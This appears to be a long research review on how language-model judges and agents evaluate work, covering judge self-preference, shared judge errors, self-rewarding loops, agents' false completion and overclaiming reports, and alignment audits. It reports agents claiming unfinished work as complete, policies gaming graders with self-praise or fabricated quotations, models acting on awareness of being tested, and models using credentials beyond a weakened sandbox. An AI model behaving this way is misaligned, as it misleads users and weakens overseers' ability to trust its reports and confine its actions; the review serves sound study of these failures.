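HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, includes criteria that require more judgement, such as whether the tone is suitable. For this benchmark, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges from different families as the reference, and adjusted for each judge's general leniency. GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100. Gemma 3 4B overrated its own by 10.9 points and those of its two larger relatives by 8.5 and 5.8. Judges favoured their own answers more on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy.

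On IFEval, a test of following instructions, rubrics produced much less self-preference than choosing between two answers, and about as much as direct scores. Yang and colleagues found that structure can help pairwise choices too. They asked strongly biased judges to pick the better answer on each of five qualities and took the majority, which reduced the bias by 31.5% on average compared with scoring each answer separately.

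### What hiding identity fixes

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, asked eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen to answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. For each answer, Ansari and colleagues calculated

answer rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

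Rank 1 is best, so a positive number means a model placed its own answer higher than the outside panel did. All eight models had a positive bias, averaging 1.22 places out of a possible seven. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, ranking its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

Counting wins alone would have given a different measure of bias, because it ignores how other judges ranked the same answers. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked it near the top, so its bias was only 0.97 places. Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own answer above just 18.8% of competing answers, but that was still 0.32 places higher than the panel ranked it.

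The judges had five criteria, including accuracy and completeness. When Ansari and colleagues removed the criteria for 100 of the questions, the average bias was almost the same, at 1.26 places. When they told the judges which model had written each answer for 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. Hiding names is therefore a weak safeguard here, probably because a model's answers follow the same conventions that it rewards as a judge. The panel could also be wrong about some answers. Doctors had not finished reviewing them, so the study measures disagreement between judges but does not show which judge was clinically right.

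Labels matter more when they directly identify the work as the judge's own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then scored one another's selections on a 7-point scale. The wording of each element was fixed, so no model could recognise its own writing style.

When selections weren't labelled by source, self-preference disappeared after Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. They then labelled each selection as the judge's own or as another language model's, sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised the score by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, regardless of which model had made the selection. In a follow-up with research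 proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a 10-point scale but lowered the score for feasibility.

Product names may have had less effect in the medical study because a model cannot always identify its own name. Removing labels still makes sense in systems that prompt a model to improve "your previous answer", but the text itself can influence the judge's scores even without labels.

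### Why judges make the same mistakes

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) argues that models from different companies can be expected to share errors because they learn from overlapping text, go through similar preference training and often receive the same grading prompts. Familiar phrasing may add to these errors. Wataoka and colleagues found in 2024 that judges give higher scores than people do to text that is predictable to the judge. Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that judges can also favour models that other developers trained on the judges' outputs. In the story experiment, each model had a recognisable pattern of choices but did not favour it, which is some evidence that familiarity is not the full explanation.

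Choosing judges from different model families does little to make their errors independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine judges from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. Errors had an average correlation of 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Kohli also cites a study by Elliot Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which gave the same wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

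More accurate judges can share more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark. The judges were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 among five smaller open-weight models.

Wrong labels in the benchmark could explain part of this. Suppose 4% of the reference labels are wrong, and each judge makes independent mistakes on 4% of pairs. The judges would appear to be 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would correlate at 0.46, because they would usually all disagree with the wrong labels. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of labels barely affected the correlation among the open-weight judges. But those judges made many more errors of their own, so the test provides little evidence about the most accurate ones.

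### Five judges, two votes

If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

At Kohli's overall average of 0.39, five judges are worth 5 / 2.56 = 1.95 votes and nine are worth 2.2. Adding more judges would never raise the total above 2.6.

Adding judges reduces random error but not a bias that all the judges share. Suppose five judges score a system out of 100, each overrates it by 4 points because of its phrasing, and each score also has random error with a standard deviation of 10. Averaging the five scores reduces that standard deviation to 4.5 if the judges' errors are independent, but only to 7.2 if the errors have a correlation of 0.39. In both cases, the average is still 4 points too high. If only the system's own model overrates it by 4 points, the average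 is 0.8 points too high. A mixed panel can therefore reduce the effect of one model's self-preference. The five-family committee that Pombal and colleagues tested reduced it but did not eliminate it.

Kohli's nine-judge panel got 72.0% of the sentence pairs right, and its best member got 71.8%. If the judges had erred independently, the panel would have got about 94% right. The judges agreed unanimously on 319 pairs but were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. More complex voting rules closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent errors, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

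Adding weak judges to strong ones adds independent information, but not necessarily accuracy. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%.

Shared errors also make small differences look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues compared two statistical tests on samples of 100 answer pairs. One test treated every vote as independent, and the other avoided overstating certainty by counting each pair once. In one category, in 28% of samples, only the test that treated votes as independent found a significant difference.

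### Self-rewarding loops and hidden answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran a self-rewarding loop on school mathematics problems and hid the correct answers from the judge. The policy, Qwen3-4B, had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers the judge passed from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's scores did not inflate.

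The size of the gap follows from the judge's two kinds of error:

pass rate − accuracy = (share wrong × pass rate on wrong answers) − (share correct × fail rate on correct answers)

The gap therefore cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, which was about 80% here. When the policy could write out its reasoning, its accuracy before training was 84%, and the gap after training was only 9 points. Self-rewarding is most dangerous on problems the model usually gets wrong, which are often the ones developers want it to learn.

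The wrong answers also became more convincing to other judges. Gemma 3 12B passed 76% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 92% afterwards. Even when judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all had to approve an answer, they passed 55% of the wrong ones, up from 44%.

Zhou cut the share of wrong answers that the judge passed from 72% to 1.2% by making the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's. Asking the judge to solve the problem while checking the answer had not helped, because the proposed answer influenced its solution. When used as a training reward, the commit-first method kept the pass rate on wrong answers at zero.

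A judge that works independently passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. In this experiment, the judge solved about 93% of the problems the policy got wrong. A judge would normally have a much smaller advantage over a copy of itself. Like majority voting, the method also needs answers that a program can compare.

Other training runs have failed in similar ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that accuracy collapsed late in training while the judge's reward kept rising. Giving the judge the correct answers for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. In *RecurSE* (2026), a model that checked its own judgements began to give mediocre reasoning uniformly good scores late in training, and occasionally made up quotations to justify them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a policy that raised its score by inserting praise for itself into its output.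 The developers' fixes included requiring an exact match wherever the content had only one correct form.

### When a judge's score is usable

A judge can rank two systems correctly despite making many errors, if its error rates are the same for both. Suppose system A is right 66% of the time and system B 68%, and the judge passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. It then passes 66.2% of A's answers and 67.6% of B's, which puts them in the right order. If the judge is related to A and passes 30% of A's wrong answers, A's score rises to 69.6% and the order reverses. Evaluators should therefore measure a judge's errors separately for each system, using answers they already know to be right or wrong.

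They also need to repeat the measurement as training proceeds. Zhou's judge passed 65% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards, although the judge had not changed. A second judge kept out of training cannot replace checking whether answers are correct, as the transfer to Gemma and Llama shows.

Tests of a judge should include hard cases, because a high average accuracy may come mostly from easy comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on RewardBench but 71% on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons. Kohli's panel was right on 91% of sentence pairs when all its judges agreed and 63% when they did not. A sample of trusted labels is most informative if it includes close comparisons and questions that the judge itself answers incorrectly. The sample can also help correct the judge's scores.

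## Agents' own reports that a task is finished

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as by running commands, editing files or filling in web forms. It works in a loop, planning a step, carrying it out and reading the result before planning the next. Once it has a complete solution, it usually checks its work, and it ends the loop by declaring the task finished. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent completing a proof in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The agent wrote the proof, ran Coq and got an error. It corrected the faulty step, ran Coq again without errors and declared the task complete.

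When an agent reports that a task is finished, it is scoring its work on its own terms, and many systems treat that report as the measure of success. The report stops the loop, and it is often all that a user reads before accepting the work. An agent that resumes the job later may also rely on it. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes an agent that worked on a consumer web service for six weeks and judged each cycle of its work by whether it had produced a new way of analysing the problem. All 57 cycles that it evaluated passed. Over the same period, the service's visits, sign-ups and payments were flat or zero.

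### False success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) defines false success as an agent claiming to have completed a task when the state of the environment shows it hasn't. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has refunded $686, but the airline's database has no record of the refund. A crash or a refusal would have alerted someone to the problem.

Advani used two benchmarks to measure how often agents report success on tasks they failed. In one of them, AppWorld, agents carry out tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. They finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, and separate tests check whether the apps' data changed as required. Two of the four agent designs always wrote "success", so Advani excluded them, along with runs that ended without a status. That left 1,879 failed runs, and the agent had reported success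 in 1,425 of them (75.8%). Typically it had read a lot of data and changed none of it. The share was highest on the easiest tasks (88%) and lowest on the hardest (70%). The agents used old models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

The other benchmark, tau2-bench, simulates customer service, and Advani used results from eight newer models. Of 9,876 conversations, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of the failures (36%) the agent's last message claimed an action that had not happened. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Such false claims occurred in 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result independently. That check may discourage false claims, but only one domain has it, so other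 differences could explain the gap.

These percentages are all shares of failed runs. A user who reads "your refund has been processed" needs to know how often such claims are wrong, which also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If every successful tau2-bench run also ended with a claim of completion, 616 of 8,762 claims were false, or 7%. If the same agents succeeded on only 30% of harder tasks and made false claims in the same share of failures, 45% of their claims would be false.

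Model judges were poor at catching these cases, mainly because they took confident closing language as a sign of completion. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, a simple classifier based on word frequencies caught 72% of false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it was much less accurate when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

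### Websites that mislead the agent

An agent's report that it has finished is even less reliable when the environment gives misleading signals. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 519 tasks across seven self-hosted websites. Each agent attempted every task once on the normal site and once on an altered version. The alterations included decoy records, temporary server errors and false "Saved" messages, all of which a competent user could notice and work around. A task counted as passed only if the site's stored data ended up as required.

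Six agents that read web pages as text passed an average of 22.9 percentage points fewer tasks on the altered sites. Between 54% and 85% of the runs they declared finished on those sites had failed, depending on the agent. Yin and colleagues sorted most of the failures by type. In 75% of those they sorted, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. In another 18%, it made the required changes but also altered data it should have left alone.

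The most damaging alteration was a forged confirmation that the site had saved a change when it had not. Of the 504 runs with this alteration, 70% failed. In one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return for an order and, after receiving the forged confirmation, declared the task finished without checking the order's status.

The alterations also hindered people, but less than they hindered agents. On a subset of 140 tasks, people passed 76% at the first attempt on normal sites and 66% on altered ones. Because Yin and colleagues chose alterations that would cause agents to make mistakes, their figures are a poor guide to how often agents are wrong when they declare a task finished on an ordinary website.

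### Claims of work that the agent did not do

An agent can also misreport work that nothing prevented it from doing. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as claiming to have taken an action or reached a level of completion when evidence in the agent's own context contradicts the claim. An agent that says it read a file it never opened is overclaiming, even if its conclusions are right.

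Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models five review tasks, such as auditing a billing service for security flaws or vetting a collection of proofs. The files fit within every model's context window. The researchers prompted the agents to report how they had scoped the review and did not pressure them to hide anything. The standard for coverage was lenient, because a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else.

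Even so, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). They admitted the gap in 152 of these runs, did not mention it in 213 and falsely claimed a complete review in 409. The last two groups, which Smyth and colleagues call misleading, make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The table shows six of the models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Left the gap out | Claimed a complete review |
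|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 |

Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four defects in each set of files to see whether the gaps mattered. Agents that had seen every file missed 32% of the defects, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew that the review was unfinished.

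Requiring six of the models to delegate parts of the review to other agents increased coverage, but it did not make the remaining incomplete reviews more honest. Between 83% and 100% of them were misleading, depending on the model. The exact rates may not carry over to other work, because Smyth and colleagues designed the five tasks to be demanding and refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus.

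One possible cause is training in which the grader cannot tell finished work from a convincing report of it. Claiming to have read 200 files takes far less effort than reading them, so if both earn the same reward, training can favour the claim. OpenAI has attributed false claims by its o3 model about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It reports reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. The benchmark does not test what caused this.

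### Reports in real software projects

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) compared a random sample of coding agents' reports, taken from recorded conversations with developers, with the agents' earlier actions and tool outputs. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence, and 100 contained more than one. A report can misdescribe a successful change, so the 37% isn't a failure rate for the work itself.

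Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request that the user wanted updated had not changed. Other claims misreported an observation. For example, one agent said a list had grown from 6 items to 14 when it had grown to 10.

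Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 more minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6 minutes). These figures cover only errors that someone noticed. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues asked 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure, including agents misrepresenting what they had done. The failures users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

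A language model can find many of these errors if it has the agent's records and clear instructions on what to compare. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that checks a report claim by claim, guided by their list of common errors. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct.

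### Checks that miss the error

Luo and colleagues tested whether false claims of completion come from agents that skip checking. They had ten command-line agents attempt each of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench 2.1 three times. The software that ran the agents did not tell them to verify their solutions.

For each run, three model judges located the moment when the agent first had a complete solution. Luo and colleagues then replayed the agent's commands up to that moment in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official tests to see whether this first solution was correct. The judges also recorded whether the agent's own later check exposed an error. The official tests also showed whether the solution was correct at the end of the run. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, each judge got between 77% and 87% fully right, so the judges' labels contain some error.

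Agents checked 99.5% of their first solutions, so a lack of checking was not the problem. The table gives the percentages for the later steps, for four of the agents and averaged over all ten.

| Agent | First solution correct | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Solutions that passed the agent's check and were correct | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 69.8 | 23.7 | 29.8 | 26.6 |
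| GLM-5.2 | 44.8 | 53.8 | 75.7 | 62.8 | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2 | 57.8 | 71.2 | 67.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 75.5 | 64.2 | 78.7 |
| Average of ten | 31.9 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 51.5 | 57.3 |

At the average rates, about 32 of 100 first solutions would be correct and 68 would be wrong. The agents' checks would find errors in 42 of the wrong solutions and pass the other 26, along with 29 of the correct ones. A solution that passed would therefore have only about an even chance of being correct, even though the checks rarely reject correct solutions. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time.

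Of the 42 detected errors, the agents would repair about 21. If they repaired all 42, they would gain another 21 correct solutions. If they instead detected every error but still repaired only half, they would gain about 13, perhaps fewer, since errors that are hard to detect may also be harder to fix.

The stronger agents in the table detected a smaller share of their own errors than Qwen3.5-9B did, probably because the errors they still made were less obvious. A pass from a strong agent was more reliable mainly because more of its first solutions were correct.

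Training can improve both steps. Luo and colleagues had a weaker model produce a first solution and a stronger one take over to check and repair it. They then trained the weaker model on only the stronger model's part of the successful runs. This raised the final success rates of three Qwen3.5 models by 10 to 17 points. Training on complete runs by the stronger model helped less, because those runs didn't include corrections of the kinds of mistakes the weaker model makes.

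### When the evidence of success is visible

An agent can check its work only against evidence it can see. Park and Choi tested how much this matters in a pilot experiment reported in July 2026. An agent spent six cycles editing a website's sign-up pages to attract more sign-ups. A simulator, which the agent could not access, calculated the number of sign-ups from features such as page size, amount of text and number of steps.

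The experiment compared three ways of deciding whether to keep each change. The first relied on the agent's own claim. In the second, a stronger model judged each change and was instructed to reject changes by default. It read the pages, the changes and its own past verdicts, but did not see the sign-ups. The third kept a change only if sign-ups rose. Each version ran three times, for 54 cycles in all.

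The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but sign-ups failed to rise in 56% of them. In one run that relied on its claims, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three, which included a customer testimonial, reduced them to 91. The judge was more selective, but it rejected 38% of the real improvements, and 44% of the changes it accepted had not helped. It accepted one redesign as a clear simplification, and sign-ups fell by 23.

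Park and Choi then ran a control task in which success was visible in the pages themselves. The site had to meet five requirements, including an email field, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text.

| Who decides | Accepted changes that did not help, hidden sign-ups | Accepted changes that did not help, visible requirements | Final sign-ups in the first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 56% | 50% | 76.7 |
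| The judge | 44% | 0% | 86.7 |
| Measured result | 0% (by design) | 0% (by design) | 113.0 |

The judge's error disappeared when it could compare the pages with the requirements. In the first task it could read the full pages, but nothing there showed how much a longer text or a larger page would reduce sign-ups, so a more critical judge would have had the same problem.

The agent's own verdict was uninformative in both tasks, partly because of the experiment's design. The system accepted any cycle in which the agent edited a file and gave a reason, and nobody asked the agent to check the five requirements. The experiment therefore shows that an unchecked claim is useless as a filter, but not that the same agent would have failed if it had checked the pages properly. The accepted changes were mostly harmless polishing in the control task but did real damage in the first task. The size of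 the effects is uncertain because the experiment used only three runs per version, one agent and a simple simulator.

Self-evaluation can work if the agent has access to the evidence that determines success and compares its work with that evidence. The Coq proof meets both conditions, because success means that the program accepts the proof. The forged confirmations on the altered websites meet only the first, because the agents often did not check the true status, which was one page away. If the goal is more sign-ups, a patient's recovery or a satisfied customer, inspecting the finished work is not enough, and someone has to measure the outcome.

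An evaluator can have the evidence and still fail to use it well. Advani gave some judges the full specification of each tau2-bench task, and they were still only slightly better than chance at telling false successes from real ones. Checking five requirements on a short web page is much easier than finding a missing database change in a long conversation.

### Lies, unnoticed failures and untested inferences

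False completion claims have different causes that call for different remedies. An agent lies if it asserts something it has recognised as false. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 lies more often than other recent Claude models when its deployer tells it to in the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions. Testing the work more thoroughly would not help in such a case, because the model already has the correct information.

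In an unnoticed failure, the agent has no sign that anything went wrong. Examples include Gemini 3.1 Pro's forged return confirmation and the wrong solutions that passed the terminal agents' own checks. A better check does help in these cases, such as reopening the order page after submitting the return.

An agent can also run a real test, report its result correctly and then infer too much from it. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that repaired a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the program it connects to. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would now start without hanging. It hung as soon as the user tried it with the real program. Of the 339 claims that the researchers classified, 56 treated an intermediate result as proof that something works. An agent can avoid this error by running the broader test or by reporting only what the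 narrower one covered.

Overclaimed file reviews are harder to classify as lies or mistakes. The agent's context included a record of which files it had opened, so the claim contradicts evidence it had. But an agent that writes its report without rereading a long record may make a false statement without recognising it as false. Smyth and colleagues left intent out of their definition for this reason, so their figures do not measure how often agents lie.

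### What developers report

Developers publish some results of this kind in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2026 cards include a score for false claims that a task is finished. Anthropic acknowledges in the card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on other agents' claims to users without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

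Other results suggest progress. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists large reductions in important omissions and in misleading claims about the model's own actions. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card for Claude Fable 5 gives a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The same card gives a less favourable account of Claude Mythos 5 in everyday use inside Anthropic. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes six recurring kinds of failure from 886 real sessions. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort, and it presented guesses as facts.

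A model that scores well on one test of honesty may still be misleading in another kind of work. Fable 5 had a rate of only 4.6% for coding summaries, but it gave a misleading account in 40 of its 53 incomplete file reviews.

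## Alignment tests scored by the developer's own models

System cards also report broader scores for alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developer intends. Developers want these scores for every new version, and people cannot read enough conversations to produce them, so language models now do much of the testing and grading. At Anthropic, the tester, the grader and the model being tested are usually all versions of Claude.

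### From a written standard to a rate

Anthropic published two of its auditing tools in 2025. One of them, Petri, by Fronsdal, Gupta and colleagues, starts from a short instruction, such as one to test whether a model will hide a mistake from its manager. An auditor model turns the instruction into a scenario by writing the background, playing the user and making up the results of any tools that the model under test tries to use. If an approach reveals little, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other qualities. The first release included 111 instructions and 36 qualities to score.

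Bloom, which Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues released later that year, measures one behaviour at a time. Language models interpret a written description of the behaviour, devise scenarios and run them. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how clearly the behaviour appears, and the main figure is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

The developer supplies the standard at almost every step.

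| Step | Where the standard comes from |
|---|---|
| Description of good or bad conduct | The developer, often drawing on the document that guided training |
| Scenario | An auditor model, usually the developer's own |
| Conduct | The model under test |
| Grade | A judge model, usually the developer's own, applying the description |
| Average or rate | The developer's choice of scenarios, cut-off and weights |

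The scenario is fictional, so nobody suffers a loss and the calculation doesn't include any. The rate estimates how often the judge will flag the model's conduct in scenarios the auditor can produce.

Averages also hide how bad the worst conduct was. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an average score of about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). A model would average 1.4 if 40% of its transcripts scored 2 and the rest scored 1 or, much more alarmingly, if 5% scored 9 and the rest scored 1.

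Even an accurate rate of harmful actions doesn't measure expected harm, which also depends on how much damage each action does. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but according to *Section 4a* it also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk, because a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. If harmful actions become half as common but each does ten times the damage, the expected harm is five times larger.

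### How well judges agree with people

Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 Bloom transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. With so few transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.86 is roughly 0.74 to 0.93.

A rank correlation does not detect consistent leniency. If a judge scored every transcript two points lower than a person would, the correlation would not change, but a conversation that deserved an 8 would score 6 and not be counted in the reported rate. The people labelling the transcripts were also looking for the behaviour in the written description, so their agreement with the judge shows that the judge can apply the description, but not that the description covers what would hurt a user.

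Anthropic has also checked its judges for favouritism. *Section 4b*, which summarises another part of the same card, reports that telling Mythos Preview that Claude had written a transcript changed the score it gave by less than 0.2 points out of 10. However, judges can favour text from related models even when it isn't labelled.

Judges that search for rare events need a different check, because almost every transcript is harmless. After four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four is limited evidence that the search is reliable, because a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. One partner had built all four evaluations, so other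 kinds of incident could be harder to recognise.

### One document for training and grading

Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution, a document describing the character and conduct it wants Claude to have. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 lists "constitutional adherence" among its alignment measures. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, also guides training and evaluation.

Scoring a model against the document it was trained on makes sense if the aim is to find out whether training worked. A low score for adherence shows that the model did not learn what the document requires. But any gap in the document affects the training and the grade in the same way. For example, a specification might forbid false statements but not cover leaving out unwelcome facts. A model trained on it might truthfully tell a patient that a drug is effective without mentioning that it interacts badly with one the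 patient already takes. A judge using the same specification would find no deception, but a doctor reading the conversation would object to the omission.

Ambiguous wording in the document has a similar effect. If the policy and the judge both learned from it, they may interpret "helpful" or "reasonable" in the same unintended way. Running more scenarios will not expose the misreading, because the judge applies it every time it grades.

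The choice of scenarios also matters, because an average over many kinds of conduct can hide a weakness in one of them. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit. But in tests by Smyth and colleagues, when the model's review of files was incomplete, it usually claimed the review was complete.

Developers also use written standards to screen training data. A model reads each example and rejects any that break the rules. Passing this screen does not guarantee that the data is safe to train on. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026), a stress test at Anthropic, found that data that had passed a safety screen could still make a small research model misaligned.

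The screen judged examples one by one, but misalignment is a property of the model trained on all of them. *Emergent Misalignment* had already shown that training a model on narrow data, in that case insecure code, can change its behavior in unrelated areas, but a reader could see what was wrong with the code. Balcells Obeso and colleagues were trying to defeat the screen and had many attempts, so their result is weak evidence of how often ordinary data that passes a screen causes misalignment. It does mean that developers have to test the trained model even when the data looks clean.

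### Conduct under test

Even a correct grade describes only what the model did in a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Signs of it may appear in the model's reasoning or only in its internal activations. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that recognises tests and is capable of deception could appear benign during them and behave differently after release. According to OpenAI, evaluation awareness has already affected the results of alignment evaluations.

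Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, acts on its awareness of being evaluated more often than earlier Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the scoring method. For each audit transcript, an investigator examines the model's internal activations, and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

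The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model acted on it.

Anthropic infers that Mythos 5.2's behaviour in real use is harder to predict but still rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). The low rating is based partly on a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The drop could be because Mythos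 5.2 behaves more safely, recognises tests better, or both.

cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives almost no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection is a good one, because the 43% figure alone leaves the true rate of misconduct almost unconstrained. Suppose an audit finds misconduct in 1% of transcripts, none of them among the 43%. If the aware transcripts would otherwise have gone like the rest, the true rate is 1.8%. If awareness suppressed misconduct in all of them, it is 44%. And if awareness changed only harmless choices, such as the wording of a refusal, the true rate is still 1%. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to act consistently whether or not it suspects a test, so awareness need not distort the result, but someone has to measure whether it does.

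Researchers can use steering to estimate how test awareness affects a model's behavior. They find a pattern in the model's activations that represents being in a test, suppress it, and run the scenarios again. When Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, the model behaved slightly worse. The same kind of intervention increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. These results are rough estimates because steering suppresses only the patterns researchers have found and may disturb other parts of the model's processing.

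AISI ran a cybersecurity test in which Mythos 5 did worst and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains the improvement. The models' conduct in the test is consistent with both explanations.

### Why a failure can count for more than a pass

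In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The reported problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

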